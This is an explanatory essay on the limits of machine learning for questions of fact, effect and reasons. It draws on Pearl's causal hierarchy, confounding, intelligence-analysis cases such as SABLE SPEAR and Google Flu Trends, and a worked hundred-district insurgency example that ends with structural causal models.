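# What Machine Learning Can and Cannot Say About Causes and Intentions

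## Questions about facts, effects and reasons

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs derive rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Companies use it to recommend films and rate credit, doctors use it to find disease in images of the retina, and intelligence agencies use it to sift more surveillance data than their staff could look at. Each use relies on patterns in old records that also hold in new ones. Researchers disagree about whether such patterns can also show what would happen if a government or a doctor acted differently, or why a person, a group or a state acted as it did.

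A question of fact is about what is the case or what will be, such as which villages a militia attacked last month or which it will attack next. A question of effect is about what would change if someone acted, for example whether attacks would fall if the army patrolled more. A question of reasons is about why an actor did something, for example what the militia's commander wanted when he chose those villages. Effects and reasons are easy to confuse because English uses "why" for both. Someone who asks why attacks rose may want a cause that nobody intended, such as a drought, or may want to know what the attackers hoped to gain.

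### A hundred districts

Suppose an army fighting an insurgency keeps a record of 100 districts over one year. For each district, the record shows whether the population was hostile or friendly to the army, whether the army patrolled there, and whether insurgents attacked. The numbers are invented and small enough to check by hand.

| Population | Patrols | Districts | Districts with an attack | Share |
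|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Yes | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Hostile | No | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Friendly | Yes | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Friendly | No | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| All | Yes | 50 | 21 | 42% |
| All | No | 50 | 14 | 28% |

The question of fact is easy to answer from the table. Attacks hit 42% of the patrolled districts and 28% of the unpatrolled ones. If next year resembles this one, we can also use the table to forecast attacks. An officer who knows only that a district has patrols should put the chance of an attack there at 42%, and one who also knows that the population is hostile should put it at 50%.

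Now a general asks whether to withdraw the patrols, which is a question of effect. Overall, patrolled districts did worse than unpatrolled ones by 14 percentage points, which seems to favour withdrawal. But within both the hostile and the friendly groups, patrolled districts did better by ten points. The counts alone are not enough to determine which comparison answers the general's question.

Reasons are even harder to infer from the data, because different reasons could produce the same six rows. The army may have sent 40 of its 50 patrols into hostile districts because its commanders expected attacks there, because they wanted to impress the population, or because those districts happened to lie along the good roads. The insurgents may have been targeting the soldiers themselves or officials whom the soldiers were guarding.

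### What supervised learning estimates

Much of practical machine learning is supervised learning. An algorithm receives many examples, each pairing some features (the inputs, written x) with a recorded outcome (written y). From a large family of functions, it selects one whose outputs come close to the recorded outcomes. Its users then test that function on examples they held back. The function estimates the outcome given the features. When the outcome is a yes or a no, the estimate is a probability, written P(y | x) and read "the probability of y given x".

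In *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) imagine a researcher who uses data from Portuguese schools to study how students' language skills relate to their mathematics skills. A simple linear model predicts a mathematics grade of 10.46 (out of 20) for a student with an average grade in Portuguese, plus 0.77 for every point above that average. The researcher then trains a neural network, which is far more flexible, on all the recorded features, including age and parents' education. On students left out of the training data, the average squared error is 16.0 for the linear model and 8.9 for the network.

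That is a much better forecast, but it doesn't show whether extra lessons in Portuguese would raise anyone's mathematics grade. Freiesleben and colleagues stress that, without additional assumptions, interpreting such a model reveals only associations. An association is a statistical dependence between two variables, so learning the value of one changes what to expect of the other.

For the hundred districts, a supervised learner would do little more than return the shares in the table's right-hand column. With ten thousand features and a million districts, no officer could do the work by hand, but the learner would still be estimating the same kind of quantity.

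### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the best-known account of how that quantity differs from an effect. He sorts questions into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018).

Association, the level of seeing, concerns relationships in observed data. For example, sales records are enough to show that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Association is written P(y | x), as in supervised learning, and in the district table P(attack | patrol) is 0.42.

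At the level of intervention, or doing, Pearl writes P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y if someone sets X to x from outside, rather than finding it at that value. A shop cannot predict the effect of doubling a price just by looking up sales from days when the price was high, because whatever raised the price on those days may also have affected how much customers bought. For the districts, P(attack | do(patrol)) is the share that insurgents would attack if the army patrolled all of them, regardless of what now determines where it patrols. The general needs to compare this share with P(attack | do(no patrol)), but neither can be read directly from the table.

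Counterfactuals, the level of imagining, concern what would have happened in a given case had something been different. For example, Pearl asks what Joe, who left college after two years, would earn now if he had finished. For one of the 21 districts that had both a patrol and an attack, the question is whether it would have escaped the attack without the patrol. Even a perfect experiment can't answer this, since nobody can run the same year in the same district twice. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, notes that in practice analysts can assess what may happen next and commanders can act on it, but they rarely learn what another choice would have brought.

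Pearl's rule is that a question at one level needs information from that level or a higher one. Adding more records from a lower level doesn't help. Pearl attached to this rule a harsh verdict on the learning systems of 2018. That verdict is now dated, but the rule still applies as algorithms improve because it concerns what is in the data. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) presents a current version of the scheme. It still places supervised learning at the level of seeing, along with unsupervised learning, which looks for groupings in data without recorded outcomes. It places multi-armed bandits, which are algorithms that try out actions and learn from the payoffs, at the level of doing.

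The level of question that machine learning can answer therefore depends on whether the data come from observation or intervention. If the army had chosen which districts to patrol by lot, and had done so for enough districts, simple arithmetic would be enough to estimate the average effect of patrols.

Pearl lists "Why?" among the counterfactual questions, with the example of whether aspirin stopped a headache. Here "why" means "which cause produced this outcome?", though it could be misread as a question about intentions. Pearl's hierarchy has no separate level for questions about what an actor was trying to achieve.

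The epidemiologists Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, similarly divide data science into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction, the last of which includes causal inference. Counting the people with diabetes in a health database is description. Working out which intensive care patients are likely to die within a week is prediction. Estimating how the number of deaths would have differed if everyone, rather than no one, had been screened for bowel cancer is causal inference. Description and prediction both belong to Pearl's level of seeing.

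Hernán and colleagues argue that prediction lends itself to automation because it needs only a large dataset of inputs and outputs, an algorithm that maps one to the other, and a measure of how well the mapping does. Once experts have chosen the question and the data, the algorithm can take over. Causal inference also requires experts to supply knowledge of what affects what, usually as assumptions that the data cannot verify. No score computed from observational data (records of what happened without anyone assigning the causes by experiment) can therefore show that a causal estimate is accurate. Hernán and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that predicts which patients with heart failure will die within five years. A previous stay in hospital may be a useful predictor, but this does not mean that keeping patients out of hospital would save lives.

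They allow an exception for the board game Go, where the distinction between prediction and causal inference stops mattering because the program has the complete rules and can play as many practice games as needed, each of which is an experiment. Self-driving cars come close, since physical laws govern what a car does when nobody brakes. Chronic disease is nothing like Go, and an insurgency surely isn't either.

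Hernán and colleagues also object to calling causal inference "explanation". A randomised trial can measure how much a drug helps without showing how it works. The result is then a good basis for deciding whether to prescribe the drug, but a poor explanation of why it helps.

### Confounders, causal graphs and identification

The general can't read the effect of patrols directly from the table, usually because of a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them associated even if neither affects the other. Hernán and colleagues give the example of smoking in pregnancy and infant deaths. Women who smoke while pregnant differ from those who don't in how much they drink, what they eat and what prenatal care they can get, and each of these affects the baby's chance of survival. Some of the difference in deaths between the two groups would therefore remain even if smoking did no harm.

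In the districts, hostility is the obvious candidate for a confounder, but whether it is one depends on what affects what. Researchers set out their views on this in a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which. If one arrow runs from hostility to patrols and another from hostility to attacks, hostility is a confounder. If heavy-handed patrols made people hostile, the first arrow runs the other way and hostility is a consequence of the patrols. A researcher who leaves out an arrow between two variables is claiming that neither directly affects the other, and Pearl points out that a graph's assumptions lie in these missing arrows.

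An analyst who has a graph and a question can check whether the data can answer that question. Identification means showing that the data and the stated assumptions together allow only one answer. It comes before estimation, which means calculating that answer from a limited sample. Pearl describes identification as a mechanical procedure in which the analyst supplies the question and the assumptions and gets back either a formula to apply to the data or the result that the question is "non-identifiable". If the question is non-identifiable, a bigger sample of the same variables only gives a more precise estimate of something other than the effect.

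Elin (2025), in *The mathematical machinery of causal inference*, brings this order of work into intelligence analysis, and makes identification the gate that a claim has to pass. The reason is peculiar to the field: an adversary can engineer correlations. Insurgents who know that the army counts attacks can hold their fire in the very districts they want the soldiers to leave. Viruses and share prices may be hard to predict, but they don't read the analyst's reports and arrange the data accordingly. (Traders might.)

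### Missing facts and missing explanations

Symon and Tarapore (2015), in *Defense Intelligence Analysis in the Age of Big Data*, distinguish "intelligence gaps" from "knowledge gaps". Tarapore later wrote that he and Paul Symon, a former head of Australia's Defence Intelligence Organisation, had coined the second term. Intelligence gaps are questions with discoverable answers, such as how well the aircraft on China's new carrier perform or where the ship is on patrol. How Beijing would use the ship in a crisis is a knowledge gap. It has no single lasting answer because Beijing has not yet made the decisions that would settle it, and they conclude that more data cannot close it. They judge that large datasets help most with who, what, where and when, and less with why and how.

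Their knowledge gaps mostly concern the future. A different working distinction is more useful for explanation, though it isn't settled terminology. An information gap is a missing fact that more or better data could supply, such as who shipped what and when. A knowledge gap is a missing explanation of facts we already have, such as what produced them or why an actor made a particular choice. If the army has lost the patrol logs for March, it has an information gap. It has a knowledge gap if it has every log but still can't explain why the patrolled districts saw more attacks, or why the insurgents struck where they did.

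Once the line moves, the definition of a knowledge gap no longer rules out closing one with data. Assigning patrols at random would produce direct evidence of their effects. A captured letter might give the insurgent commander's reasons, in which case the explanation was missing only because a fact was missing (though someone must still judge whether the commander wrote the letter to mislead). It is disputed whether data already in the archive can also close such gaps. SCSP and CETaS's *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (2025), a joint report by an American and a British research group, makes a similar division, treating scarce and inconsistent data as one challenge for AI and modelling individuals' decisions as another.

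An older and more famous distinction, between secrets and mysteries, looks like the same one but isn't. Joseph Nye drew it in testimony to a US commission (*Testimony of Joseph Nye*, 1996). A secret is something a spy can steal, such as the size of a warhead on a Soviet missile. A spy can't steal the answer to a mystery, because the people who would be stolen from don't know it either. Boris Yeltsin, for example, couldn't have said whether he would be in power in a year's time. Gregory Treverton, who like Nye had held a senior post on the US National Intelligence Council, preferred to speak of puzzles and mysteries. In *Risks and Riddles* (Smithsonian magazine, 2007), Treverton wrote that a puzzle has an answer even when nobody has found it, while a mystery depends on the future interaction of many factors, so an analyst can only frame it. The plot of the 11 September hijackers was a mystery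 until they boarded the planes, after which it became a puzzle and investigators picked up the trail easily.

Both versions depend on whether an answer exists yet. The distinction between information gaps and knowledge gaps depends on whether the missing thing is a fact or an explanation, and the two distinctions do not always match. Whether the insurgents will attack a given district next spring is a mystery, but the missing thing is a fact. Why they attacked it last spring calls for an explanation, but the commander who gave the order may well know the answer, which makes it closer to a secret in Nye's terms.

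Writers on intelligence disagree about how to classify intentions. Smith (2016), in *The Importance of Why*, a US Army colonel's master's thesis, ties puzzles to what an adversary will do and mysteries to why the adversary has emerged. The official British review of intelligence on Iraq's weapons, led by Lord Butler in 2004, counts an enemy's intentions among things knowable in principle, and "what a leader truly believes" among the mysteries, in a passage quoted by geopolitic.ro (2024). This division is awkward because what people intend depends heavily on what they believe. Treverton argues that the choice of category did damage in the case of Iraq. American agencies treated Saddam Hussein's weapons as a puzzle to be solved with technical detail, and got it wrong. Had they asked about his thinking, they might have wondered whether he feared his neighbours more than the United States and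 was boasting of weapons he did not have.

Political forecasts can also change the events they predict by leading someone to act. *Myth of the AI Oracle* (Brenner, 2026) explains this by comparison with the weather. Carrying an umbrella doesn't stop the rain, but governments react to one another's moves. When a forecast prompts action, answering a question of fact about next year also requires answering a question about the effect of that action.

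### Four positions

Four positions recur on how far patterns in data can answer these questions. Some hold that correlation is enough. *Big Data and Strategic Intelligence* (Lim, 2015) describes this as the view that, with enough data, knowing that something is happening is enough to respond adequately, without knowing why. Others, including Pearl and Hernán, hold that drawing causal conclusions from observational data requires causal assumptions from outside the data. Researchers in causal discovery, which uses algorithms to infer causal graphs from data, argue that causes can be learned from data, at least in part and under general conditions. A tradition concerned with human action holds that explaining what people do means understanding their reasons, the aims and beliefs in light of which they chose to do it.

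## The view that correlation is enough

The best-known defence of correlation is a short magazine essay, *The End of Theory* (Anderson, 2008). Anderson, then editor of Wired, argued that organisations with petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) can stop forming hypotheses about how the world works. He said algorithms will find patterns that no scientist thought to look for, and that those patterns are good enough to act on. He wanted science to copy Google, which ranks web pages by the links that lead to them, without explaining why one page is better than another. He applied the same reasoning to human behaviour: "Who knows why people do what they do? The point is they do it".

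Anderson's main scientific example was the biologist Craig Venter, who sequenced DNA in bulk from seawater and air and found thousands of unknown species. Venter couldn't say what they looked like or how they lived. He inferred that a species was new only from a sequence unlike any other in the database. This was a real discovery, but it established only that the species exist. Advertising, another of Anderson's examples, is different because choosing which ad to show is an intervention. But Google can show different ads to different users and count the clicks, so it doesn't have to rely on old records.

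Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier made a milder version popular in their book *Big Data* (2013). They held that knowing what happens is often good enough without knowing why, though they did not think theory was ending. They gave the example of a traveller who saves money by knowing when air fares tend to fall, without understanding how airlines set them. They also suggested that if millions of medical records showed that cancer patients who took aspirin with orange juice went into remission, the reason might matter less than the fact that the patients lived.

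### Two cultures of statistics

Statisticians had already debated a more technical version of this argument. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) described two cultures. Members of the data modelling culture assume a form for the process that produced the data, such as a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. They estimate the weights and treat them as facts about the world. Members of the algorithmic culture treat the process as unknown and look for any function that predicts well on cases held back for testing. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and thought they were misled, because if the assumed form is wrong, the conclusions describe the model and not nature.

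Breiman backed this up with records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Guessing that everyone survives gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, a standard data model, lowers it to 17.4%, and a random forest, in which many partly randomised decision trees vote on the answer, lowers it to 12.3%. Two variables that had ranked low in the regression also stood out in the forest, and either one alone predicted survival nearly as well as all the variables together. Breiman concluded that more accurate models also give more reliable information about the underlying mechanism.

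That is a stronger claim than "correlation is enough", and some of Breiman's own evidence counts against it. The two hepatitis variables were highly correlated, so the forest could not show which of them, if either, affected survival. Breiman also found that many different models can predict about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. There are about 140,000 ways to pick five variables out of thirty, and many of the resulting equations predict about equally well but imply that different variables matter. When he trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data from different starting points, he got 32 distinct solutions with about the same error, so predictive accuracy gave no basis for choosing among them.

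### Umbrellas and rain dances

The narrower claim that some decisions need only a prediction is easier to defend. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, imagine a policymaker facing a drought who needs to know whether rain dances cause rain in order to decide whether to pay for one. Another policymaker, who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella, only needs to know how likely rain is.

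They make the distinction exact with a little calculus. Write X₀ for the decision, Y for the outcome (rain) and π for the payoff, which depends on both. The effect of a small change in the decision on the payoff is

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the decision's value at a given level of rain, so calculating it requires a forecast of Y. The second term contains ∂Y/∂X₀, the effect of the decision on the rain, which requires causal inference. For the rain dance, the first term is zero, because a dance has no value apart from any rain it brings. For the umbrella, ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero, so only the forecast matters.

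But the claim that umbrellas have zero effect on rain is causal. We could not establish it from rainfall records, since umbrellas and rain go together in almost any dataset. We know it because we know roughly how rain works. So even a decision that calls only for a prediction rests on a causal assumption, though usually one so obvious that nobody writes it down.

Their real example concerns Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, which covers around 500,000 hip and knee replacements a year at roughly $15,000 each. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile if the patient dies soon afterwards. Kleinberg and colleagues took 98,090 patients who had the operation in 2010, trained a model on two-thirds of them using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, and tested it on the rest. Overall, 4.2% of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery.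 Among the 1% whom the model ranked as riskiest, 43.5% did. (This figure is from the paper's table. The text gives 56%, but the lower figure fits better with the statement that these patients account for a tenth of all futile operations.) They estimate that replacing the riskiest tenth of patients with eligible patients of average risk would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and free $158 million, but would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year.

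Using the forecast doesn't require knowing why these patients die, but setting up the problem took causal judgement. Kleinberg and colleagues left out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself may have caused some of them. They also had to ask whether the riskiest patients were in the most pain and so had the most to gain from surgery. Visits for joint pain, physiotherapy and joint injections didn't vary significantly with predicted risk, which is some reassurance that they weren't.

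Tuning a model for prediction also makes its coefficients harder to interpret. In another of their examples, ordinary regression estimates one coefficient at 1, give or take 0.001, and another at 4, give or take 10. Shrinking the second towards zero may improve the forecast because the estimate is mostly noise, but the shrunken number isn't an estimate of how much that variable matters.

The test separates the examples from *Big Data*. Buying a plane ticket is an umbrella problem, since one traveller's purchase hardly affects the fare. Prescribing aspirin with orange juice is a rain dance problem, because the doctor needs to know what the combination does, and the patients who took it may have been healthier to begin with. In the hundred districts, stationing ambulances where attacks are likely is an umbrella problem, assuming that ambulances don't attract or deter attacks, while the general's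 decision about patrols is a rain dance problem.

### SABLE SPEAR

Intelligence agencies have many umbrella problems, where a good prediction is enough to act on, and an American project called SABLE SPEAR shows how much finding patterns can help with such problems. In spring 2019 Brian Drake, who led a Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) team studying the global trade in illicit fentanyl, proposed hiring a small Silicon Valley start-up to map the whole trafficking network in near real time. Craig Dudley, the division chief who managed the work, described the project in the CIA's journal Studies in Intelligence in March 2021.

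Drake's team told the company which datasets were likely to be valuable and described some basic patterns of the trade. Otherwise the company worked from open sources and its own research. It had to show the evidence for each finding to the standard analysts follow in finished reports. Its system looked for the combination of traits that marked an illicit actor online, then searched for the same combination elsewhere.

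Four months later the company reported twice as many companies engaged in illicit activity as the analysts had found, five times as many people and ten times as many illicit activities. The DIA's analysts judged some of the entities to be false positives, and the company used their feedback to correct the algorithm.

Dudley gives no false-positive rate, which makes the headline figures hard to interpret. Suppose the analysts had a list of 100 people and the system returned 500. If 5% of those were wrong, it would have found 475 real traffickers, but if half were wrong, it would have found 250. Either would be a big improvement on 100, but the second would put 250 innocent people on the list.

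This matters more because the team then built a "criminality index" that scored each entity by its apparent offences. Someone who posted 30 advertisements for fentanyl scored higher than someone who posted four, and also selling cocaine or counterfeit documents raised the score further. Dudley writes that the scores helped to prioritise entities for validation and arrest, not for extensive investigation. But the index measures visible activity rather than importance, so a wholesaler who never advertises could score lower than a desperate street dealer.

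SABLE SPEAR closed a large information gap. The DIA learned much more about who was selling fentanyl, through which companies and along which routes, and who held the largest market shares. But the knowledge gap stayed mostly open, because a map of the network doesn't show why traffickers chose those routes or what would happen to the supply if police arrested the largest sellers.

Dudley largely agrees. He places the system's achievement at the level of association in Pearl's hierarchy, treats intervention as the next thing to experiment with, and leaves counterfactuals to human analysts. But he is more optimistic about the next step than the method seems to justify. He suggests that an algorithm could work out the effect of removing someone from a network from earlier cases in which a similar person left a similar network. But people leave for different reasons, and if most of the earlier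 cases were dealers who quit because business was bad, the police could learn little about the effect of an arrest from a later fall in sales. Dudley also infers that similar methods could track missile deployments and the planning of extremist groups, but unlike fentanyl sellers, who need to find customers, missile units don't have to advertise.

### Forecasting world events

Competitions to forecast world events show that it is possible to predict events accurately without explaining why they happen. On the website Metaculus, entrants put probabilities on events such as elections and ceasefires and earn points for accuracy. In the Metaculus Cup of summer 2025, an AI system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants.

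ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of AI models with human forecasters, uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the comparison, reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters (people with a long record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 0.101 for the best language model. If models kept improving at the same rate, it expected them to match superforecasters around the end of 2026.

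A system that puts the chance of a coup at 80% gets the same score whether it has understood the plotters or only learned that certain headlines tend to come before coups, so a good score is not evidence of a good explanation. But these results don't vindicate Anderson either. The systems run on language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can read the news before they answer. That text is full of explanations of why governments and armies act as they do, so the systems have been exposed to many theories of coups even though nobody programmed one into them.

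### When the pattern changes

Google Flu Trends was once a favourite example of what correlation could do, and Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier opened their book with it. Google's engineers compared 50 million common search terms with official American figures on doctor visits for flu-like illness, and kept the 45 that best matched those figures. Google could then estimate flu levels with a lag of about a day, compared with a week or two for the official figures.

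Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of swine flu in 2009, which came outside the usual season. After Google revised the system, it began to overestimate flu. Lazer and colleagues, in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), found that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, at one point by more than a factor of two. Official figures that were three weeks old gave a better estimate of current flu levels.

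They suggested two causes. With 50 million candidate terms and only 1,152 data points, some terms were bound to fit for reasons unrelated to flu. Searches about high-school basketball fit because the season is in winter, and the engineers had to recognize that these were irrelevant and remove them by hand. Google had also kept changing its search engine, for example by suggesting related searches, and that changed what people typed. The searches did contain useful information, since combining them with the older official figures worked better than using either alone. But the fit to past data did not show when the relationship between searches and flu was about to change.

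The statistician David Cox had raised the general problem in a comment printed with Breiman's paper. Cox accepted that a black box might be best for short-term economic or flood forecasts, where the near future resembles the recent past. But people often want predictions for quite different conditions. Cox's examples were the future course in Britain of variant CJD, the human form of mad cow disease, and the effect on American cancer rates of cutting medical X-rays by 10%. The X-ray example involves an intervention. Predicting the course of variant CJD is hard even without one, because the early years of a new epidemic are a poor guide to the later ones. Breiman replied "I agree" to this passage, and recommended combining data with scientific common sense and subject knowledge where the data were thin.

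Some outcomes are hard to predict even without such a break. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, note that predictions about people's lives can be surprisingly inaccurate despite advances in algorithms. To find out why, they interviewed 40 families from a study that had followed its participants for decades. It is not obvious that any realistic amount of data would be enough to predict such outcomes accurately, despite Anderson's promise that "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves."

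### Predictions that change the outcome

A model can also go wrong because people act on its predictions. Suppose a hospital gives a harsh treatment to all 200 of its patients with a certain cancer. Of the 100 with fast-growing tumours, 40 die within a year, and of the 100 with slow-growing tumours, 20 die. A model trained on these records correctly predicts risks of 40% and 20% for the two groups. The doctors conclude that the treatment does little for the high-risk group and stop giving it to them to spare them the side effects. But the treatment was saving lives, and without it 60 of the next 100 such patients die.

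These numbers are invented, but *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* sets out the problem formally. The usual checks may not catch it. In the example, high-risk patients still die more often than low-risk ones, and the gap has grown from 20 to 40 percentage points, so the model appears better at telling the groups apart. The formal results cover only simple cases, in which the hospital previously treated everyone alike and now decides by a cut-off in predicted risk. The paper recommends judging such models mainly by how they change treatment and what then happens to patients, and less by how well they predict.

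The opposite can also happen. If the army reinforces every district that a model flags and the insurgents stay away, the model will look wrong because it was useful. In both cases the response to the prediction changes the outcome, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is no longer zero, and what seemed to be a pure prediction problem, like the umbrella, has become a causal one, like the rain dance.

### Can analysis do without theory?

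Anderson's essay also claimed that science could do without models altogether, and philosophers still debate that claim. Princeton CITP's *The End of Theory?* (2008) rebutted the essay within days, calling it "a new low point" for Wired. The essay quotes Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, as saying that people can increasingly succeed without models. Norvig's more detailed objection, *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, denies that he said it, calls the statement silly, and reports that Anderson later explained, "I was going for a reaction".

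Norvig argues that even the simplest forecast from data relies on some theory. If a coin lands heads 513 times in 1,000 tosses, we might put the chance of heads on the next toss at about 51%. In doing so, we assume that the future will be like the past and that the price of gold doesn't affect the coin. A spelling corrector that learns from data likewise relies on the assumption that small errors are more common than large ones.

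Those theories are rather thin, however. The more interesting question is whether machine learning needs domain theory, meaning substantive knowledge from outside the dataset about what can affect what in a subject, and how. Termine, Ratti and Facchini argue in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* that a model can be built without it. They contrast machine learning with a standard model of epidemics, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and removed people and links the groups by equations. Writing those equations requires some knowledge of how infections spread.

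An engineer who has trained a neural network to spot signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans can retrain it to detect arthritis in knee scans of a similar format. The engineer has to adjust a few settings but doesn't need to learn anything about knees. Older systems needed an expert to pick out useful features, such as the thickness of the brain's cortex, but newer ones find their own. Termine and colleagues accept that builders sometimes use domain theory. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, uses a great deal of it, but they claim only that accurate models don't require it.

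Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, rejects the idea of theory-free learning. Any inference from observed cases to new ones needs background assumptions, and Andrews thinks this has been generally accepted since the philosopher David Hume. In successful scientific uses of machine learning, researchers rely on theory when they formulate the problem, collect the data, and design, train and evaluate the model. Researchers who try to suppress their assumptions still have them, and are more likely to mistake an accident of their methods for a discovery.

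Termine and colleagues disagree with Andrews less than it first appears. They agree that scientists need domain theory to use a model. They also agree that datasets depend on theory, since someone had to decide which scans show Alzheimer's, and they call this "theory-infection". They don't count it against their claim because they treat preparing the data as separate from building the model, while Andrews considers the whole process. Termine and colleagues seem to be right about building the model, since an engineer who knows nothing about knees can build a good detector of arthritis from a well-labelled set of scans.

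But Termine and colleagues specify in a footnote that by "good" they mean accurate on new data drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Google Flu Trends no longer had such data once people's searches changed. If another hospital uses different scanners, the engineer needs either someone who knows whether the difference matters or a fresh set of labelled scans to test on. Fresh knee scans are easy to get, but an analyst forecasting the next war has no such test set and has to judge from knowledge of the countries involved whether the old patterns still apply.

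## The view that causal conclusions need causal assumptions

An analyst who judges whether old patterns still apply is using knowledge that isn't in the data. Pearl and Hernán think causal conclusions from observational data always need such knowledge, as do Wang, Richardson and Robins in *Causal Inference* (2025), and the hundred districts show why.

### Two models, one table

Suppose that people in some districts resented the government long before the patrols began. Commanders sent most of their patrols to these hostile districts, and insurgents found it easier to attack there. Hostility is then a confounder, and a fair comparison has to hold it constant. Suppose also that half of the districts are hostile. If the army patrolled everywhere, insurgents would attack 50% of hostile districts and 10% of friendly ones, or 30% overall. If it patrolled nowhere, they would attack 60% and 20%,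 or 40% overall. Patrols cut attacks by ten percentage points, so the general should keep them.

Now suppose that the patrols came first. The army picked 50 districts more or less at random, and the soldiers' searches and roadblocks turned people against them, so that 80% of the patrolled districts became hostile and only 20% of the others did. Patrols then affect attacks partly through hostility, so holding hostility constant would leave out part of the effect the general wants to know. Among districts with the same attitude, patrols still lower the chance of an attack by 10 points. But they also raise the share of hostile districts by 60 points, and a hostile district is 40 points more likely to be attacked, which adds 24 points. The total effect is a rise of 14 points, the raw difference between 42% with patrols and 28% without, so on this model the general should withdraw the patrols.

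Both models generate the same table. In the hostility-first model, 50 districts are hostile, and the army patrols 80% of those and 20% of the rest, which gives groups of 40, 10, 10 and 40. In the patrols-first model, the army patrols 50 districts, and 80% of those and 20% of the rest turn hostile, which gives the same four groups. The share of attacks within each group is also the same. Data on a million districts would give the same percentages with less random error. A neural network trained on that data would learn the same function under either model and score equally well on held-out districts.

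Pearl analyzes a graph with the same shape as the hostility-first model, in which one variable affects two others and one of those two affects the other. An arrow connects every pair of variables, so the graph would fit any data and has no testable implications. Confidence in the answer must therefore depend entirely on the assumptions.

The table does rule out some answers. Patrolling everywhere would change nothing in the 21 districts that had both a patrol and an attack, while each of the 50 districts without patrols might or might not be attacked. Insurgents would therefore attack between 21 and 71 districts if the army patrolled everywhere and, by the same reasoning, between 14 and 64 if it patrolled nowhere. So the effect of patrols on the attack rate lies between a fall of 43 percentage points and a rise of 57. With a yes-or-no cause and a yes-or-no outcome, this range is always 100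 points wide and always includes zero. Even this range assumes that patrols in one district don't affect attacks in the next, which is doubtful if insurgents can move between districts.

### What dates can settle

The obvious reply is to look up the dates. If a survey found the hostility in January and the first patrols set out in March, the patrols-first model is in trouble. This is real progress, and nobody had to run an experiment to make it. (It isn't quite conclusive, since people may turn hostile in January because they have heard that the soldiers are coming.)

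But dates don't rule out a common cause that nobody recorded. Suppose the army patrols where the roads are good, and insurgents avoid good roads because reinforcements arrive quickly. Suppose also that among the hostile districts, 30 of the 40 with patrols and 5 of the 10 without have a good road. If patrols have no effect, and insurgents attack 40% of the hostile districts with a good road and 80% of those without one, they attack 12 + 8 = 20 of the patrolled districts and 2 + 4 = 6 of the unpatrolled ones, as in the table. Patrols can also have no effect in the friendly districts and still produce the table's numbers, if 8 of the 10 patrolled districts and 24 of the 40 others have good roads, and insurgents attack half of the districts without a good road and none of the rest.

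| Model | Attacks if the army patrols everywhere | Attacks if it patrols nowhere | Effect of patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility came first | 30% | 40% | −10 points |
| Patrols came first | 42% | 28% | +14 points |
| Roads affect both patrols and attacks | 35% | 35% | None |

The roads were there before the patrols and the attacks, so this model fits any dates the army is likely to have. An analyst who thinks of roads can add them to the record and adjust for them. But informers, terrain or the temper of the local police chief may matter in the same way, and the analyst can't tell from timestamps whether every such factor has been included.

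### Structural causal models

To say anything general about this problem, researchers need an exact definition of a model that could have produced the data. They usually use the structural causal model, which *The Foundations of Causal Inference* (Pearl, 2010) presents as a generalisation of the systems of equations that econometricians and social scientists used in the 1950s and 1960s.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as having four parts:

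- background variables, whose values come from outside the model
- the variables of interest
- a function for each variable of interest, which sets its value from some of the other variables and some of the background ones
- a probability distribution over the background variables.

The hostility-first model fits this definition if we roll three ten-sided dice for each district. The district is hostile if the first die shows 1 to 5. The army patrols a hostile district if the second die shows 1 to 8, and a friendly one if it shows 1 or 2. In a hostile district, insurgents attack if the third die shows 1 to 5 when the army patrols, or 1 to 6 when it doesn't. In a friendly district, they attack if the third die shows 1 when the army patrols, or 1 or 2 when it doesn't. The dice are the background variables and the three rules are the functions.

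Each of Pearl's three levels is now a procedure. For association, we roll the dice and record what happens. For intervention, we replace the second rule with "always patrol", leave the other rules alone and roll again. Attacks then occur in 30% of districts. For a counterfactual, we keep the dice as they fell in a particular district, change the rule and recalculate the result.

Twenty-one districts had both a patrol and an attack. In the hostile ones, the third die showed at most 5, so it also showed at most 6, and insurgents would have attacked without the patrol as well. The same goes for the friendly one, so all 21 would have been attacked even without a patrol.

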